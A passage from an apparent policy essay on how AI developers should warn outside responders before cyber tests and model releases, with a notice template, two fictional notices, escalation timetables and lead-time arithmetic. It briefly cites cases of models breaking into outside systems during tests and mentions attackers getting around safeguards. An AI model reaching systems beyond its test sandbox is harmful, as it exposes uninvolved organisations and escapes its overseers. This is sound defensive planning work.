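O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a report identify the developer and the model, give the results of its dangerous-capability tests, describe the safeguards and state how much computing power training used. A coordinator could use this information to decide which reports matter most, but a water company couldn't do much with it because it includes no date, warning signs or request. A notice to a responder needs eight things.

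| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Activity | Whether this is a test, early access or a release, and anything unusual about it |
| Time window | Start and end, with the time zone |
| Capability | What the model can do, in terms the reader's own staff would use |
| Plausible effects | What could happen to this reader's systems or customers |
| Signs | What the reader would see if it happened |
| Action requested | One or two things to do, with a deadline |
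| Contact on duty | A person who will answer during the activity and can stop it or reach someone who can |
| Handling rules | Who else may read the notice |

Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for sensitive messages, to set handling rules. TLP:RED limits a message to its individual recipients. TLP:AMBER allows sharing on a need-to-know basis within the recipient's organisation and with its clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the professional community, and TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

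### What to leave out

The notice may leak, so it shouldn't help an attacker who reads it. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing model. A notice about hacking should also omit working attack code, details of unpatched flaws, the instructions that got the model to attack, and ways around its safeguards. A water company needs to know that the model can start with a stolen password and reach the pump controls, but not which commands it used.

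Deciding how much to reveal about the signs that identify a test is harder. A platform could recognise a tester's model most easily by its network addresses and account names, but an attacker who knew these could imitate them, hoping that the platform would mistake a real attack for the test. The sender should give such details only to the few people who need them, in a separate message. The notice should also ask everyone to respond to suspicious activity as they would to any attack, whoever is behind it.

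### Two fictional notices

The first notice is about a cyber evaluation. The companies and the telephone numbers are invented.

> To: Quayside Code, security team. From: Larkmoor AI. Notice 14, sent Monday 4 January 2027.
>
> Activity: We will test whether a new model can break into computers, with some safeguards switched off. This is our first such test of this model.
>
> Time window: Monday 11 January, 09:00 UTC, to Wednesday 13 January, 17:00 UTC.
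>
> Capability: An earlier version found and exploited previously unknown flaws in web software without help.
>
> Plausible effects: We have blocked the model's internet access. If the block fails, the model could open accounts on your service, offer malicious code to projects or use stolen passwords.
>
> Signs: You may see new accounts that offer code to many projects within minutes, or logins from rented servers to accounts that normally have no such logins.
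>
> Action requested: Please name someone who can suspend accounts at any hour during the test. If you see these signs, please respond as you would to any attack, then call us. We remain responsible for the test and its effects.
>
> Contact on duty: Test safety officer, +1 202 555 0143, at any hour. The officer can stop the test.
>
> Handling rules: TLP:AMBER. Please confirm by Wednesday 6 January, 17:00 UTC, that a person has read this.

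The second is about a release. It goes to water companies through an industry group.

> **To:** Water companies. **From:** Larkmoor AI. Notice 9, sent Tuesday 8 December 2026.<br>
> **Activity:** We plan to release a new model to the public.<br>
> **Time window:** From Tuesday 2 March 2027. We will write immediately if the date changes.<br>
> **Capability:** Starting with one stolen password, the model took control of a simulated pumping station in 6 of 10 attempts. Our previous model never succeeded.<br>
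> **Plausible effects:** Our safeguards should block most attempts at misuse, but some attackers may get around them. Small companies could see more break-in attempts from the first week.<br>
> **Signs:** Repeated login attempts that change method after each failure, or an intruder who moves from office computers to pump controls within an hour.<br>
> **Action requested:** We ask you to disconnect pump controls from the internet and install overdue updates by 2 March. If you can't, please tell your industry group by 15 January so that it can help.<br>
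> **Contact on duty:** Release safety desk, +1 202 555 0178, on weekdays, and at any hour from 1 to 15 March.<br>
> **Handling rules:** TLP:GREEN. We will send an update on 12 January even if nothing has changed.

The platform gets a week because it only has to arrange cover. The water companies get 12 weeks because some will have to find a contractor and shut down equipment to update it.

### When nobody answers

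A person should acknowledge the notice and name whoever will be on duty. An automatic reply shows only that the mailbox works. An acknowledgement, like a utility's positive response to an excavator, confirms that the recipient has dealt with the message.

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies from four countries, suggests that software suppliers respond to a report of a flaw within, for example, two to three business days. It also recommends keeping these reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook them. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in was delayed in a similar inbox. Waiting three business days for a response would use up much of a week's notice, though it is reasonable for a flaw with a 90-day deadline.

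If nobody answers, the sender has to try someone else. Security Innovation's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists the routes that the firm's researchers try when they report a flaw, including the owner's preferred method, likely addresses such as "security@" and product support. Guessing an address is a poor fallback, as Stock and colleagues found when most of their first messages to such addresses bounced. A developer planning a test can collect names and phone numbers months ahead and then follow a timetable. For a week's notice, it could be:

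| Day | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the notice to the agreed contact and a deputy |
| 2 | Phones the recipient's duty number if nobody has acknowledged it |
| 3 | Phones a senior manager and asks the national incident response team for help |
| 5 | Decides whether to postpone the test, and records who hasn't answered |

If each of three routes has a 70% chance of reaching someone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is:

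1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

The routes are not independent if they all lead to the same office, which may be closed for a holiday, so the third step includes an outside team.

A recipient can't block a release by staying silent, because the notice isn't a request for permission. But if the safety plan for a test relies on a platform closing accounts quickly, the tester should wait until the platform has answered.

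### Changes, cancellation and failure

An update should have the same number as the original notice, begin with what has changed and replace the earlier version completely. The sender needs to issue one if the dates move, if a more capable version of the model replaces the one in the notice, or if someone opens an internet connection that the notice described as blocked. A cancellation should go as quickly as possible to everyone who received the notice, because some of them may be paying for a night shift.

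The sender should also say when a test has ended and, separately, when it has finished checking the records. Anthropic found break-ins two or three months after they happened, so a test can end before anyone knows that something went wrong.

A failure alert needs a strict time limit. O'Brien and colleagues cite US rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident to CISA and federal agencies one hour. Under a 72-hour limit, the whole Hugging Face break-in could have passed before anyone sent an alert. A one-hour limit is more useful and seems achievable, since the UK's AI Security Institute ended all its runs within an hour of its alarm.

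The hour should start when anyone on the test team sees signs that the model has reached an outside system, not after a full investigation like the one that delayed OpenAI's message about the Medicare break-in. The caller should give the notice number, the systems the model reached, whether the test has stopped, what to do first and when to expect the next call. The call should go ahead even if the caller doesn't know all of this yet.

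### Working out the lead time

How early a release notice should arrive depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose that a new model has helped people confirm 3,000 flaws, and that maintainers can repair 250 a week. They need 3,000 ÷ 250 = 12 weeks. If maintainers had only the June executive order's maximum of 30 days, and the full list of flaws on the first of them, they could repair:

30 ÷ 7 × 250 ≈ 1,071 flaws, or about 36%

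The rate of 250 a week is invented and may be too high. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft released a record of more than 600 fixes in July, or about 140 a week. Open-source maintainers patched about 25 a week of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them between early September and early November.

A repair also has to reach users. The Senate Commerce Committee's letter warns that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. If it takes two weeks, only the repairs from the first 16 days, covering about 571 flaws (19%), will protect anyone by day 30.

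Maintainers can prevent much more harm by repairing the worst flaws first. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 flaws would each cause $100,000 of harm if left open, 900 would each cause $10,000 and the other 1,800 would each cause $1,000. The total harm would be $40.8 million.

| Time for repairs | Flaws repaired | Harm prevented, random order | Harm prevented, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 357 | 12% | 75% |
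| 16 days | 571 | 19% | 80% |
| 30 days | 1,071 | 36% | 92% |
| 12 weeks | 3,000 | 100% | 100% |

Fixing the worst flaws first for 10 days prevents about twice as much harm as fixing flaws in random order for 30 days. This assumes that all repairs take equally long. If each of the 300 worst flaws took three times as long to fix as the others, 30 days of fixing the worst flaws first would prevent 78% of the harm.

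The ranking also has to be accurate. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, far more than the maintainers did. If a model marked the same share of the 3,000 flaws as urgent, including all the serious ones, and maintainers fixed those in random order, 30 days of repairs would prevent only 39% of the harm, barely more than with no ranking.

A rival developer can end the head start early. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the period before release as a gap in which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous generation. If attackers can use an equally capable rival model after 10 days, the gap closes then, even if the first developer had planned to wait 30. By then, maintainers who worked in random order would have prevented 12% of the harm, compared with 75% for those who started with the worst flaws. Once the gap closes, holding back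 the first model no longer keeps the capability from attackers and may keep a useful tool from defenders.

Nobody knows how long a head start will last. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that researchers haven't measured how long skilled attackers need to find an adequate substitute. It is therefore safer to plan repairs as if the head start could end at any time.

Frequent releases make this harder. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026. Maintainers could repair 1,750 flaws in that time. If every release revealed another 3,000, the backlog would grow by 1,250 per release, and maintainers would need to repair about 430 flaws a week to keep up. Later models may find fewer new flaws, but a 12-week notice period for one release would still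 overlap with the next release's notice period.

### Measuring whether the notice worked

Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Anyone who sends notices needs one too.

The easiest measure is the share of recipients who acknowledged the notice by the deadline. The sender should also record who didn't answer, because 45 replies from 50 recipients is not a good result if the other five include the platform that hosts most of the code.

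A better measure is the time between the notice arriving and the first thing the recipient does because of it, such as naming someone for the night shift or disconnecting a pump. The sender should look at the slowest tenth of recipients as well as the median, because an attacker needs only one unprepared company.

Harm avoided is much harder to measure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access to the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited didn't change.

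The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any reduction in attacks. If attackers exploit 3 of 100 disclosed flaws, the share is 3%. If firms disclose 300 and attackers still exploit 3, it drops to 1%. Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them, which fits the figures. But the study doesn't show that attackers exploited fewer flaws than before. Some of the benefit may also come later, if attackers would otherwise have found the extra flaws after a year or two.

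A coordinator that can't help everyone at once could make a fairer comparison by choosing the order by lot. If it has staff to brief only 50 small water companies a week, it could compare those it has briefed with those still waiting. Break-ins may be too rare to show a difference, but the coordinator could count how many companies in each group have disconnected their pumps.

Unannounced drills can test the failure alert before anyone needs it. CISA recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary case, but staff usually know when these will take place, a weakness shared by nuclear plants' graded exercises. For an unannounced drill, the developer could call the duty number at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, state that the call is a drill, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend an account. That person should then explain what they would do, without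 doing it.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a contact is reliable. A contact who answers correctly 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten drills in a row. Failed drills are more useful because they reveal problems that are easy to fix, such as a wrong number or an expired password.
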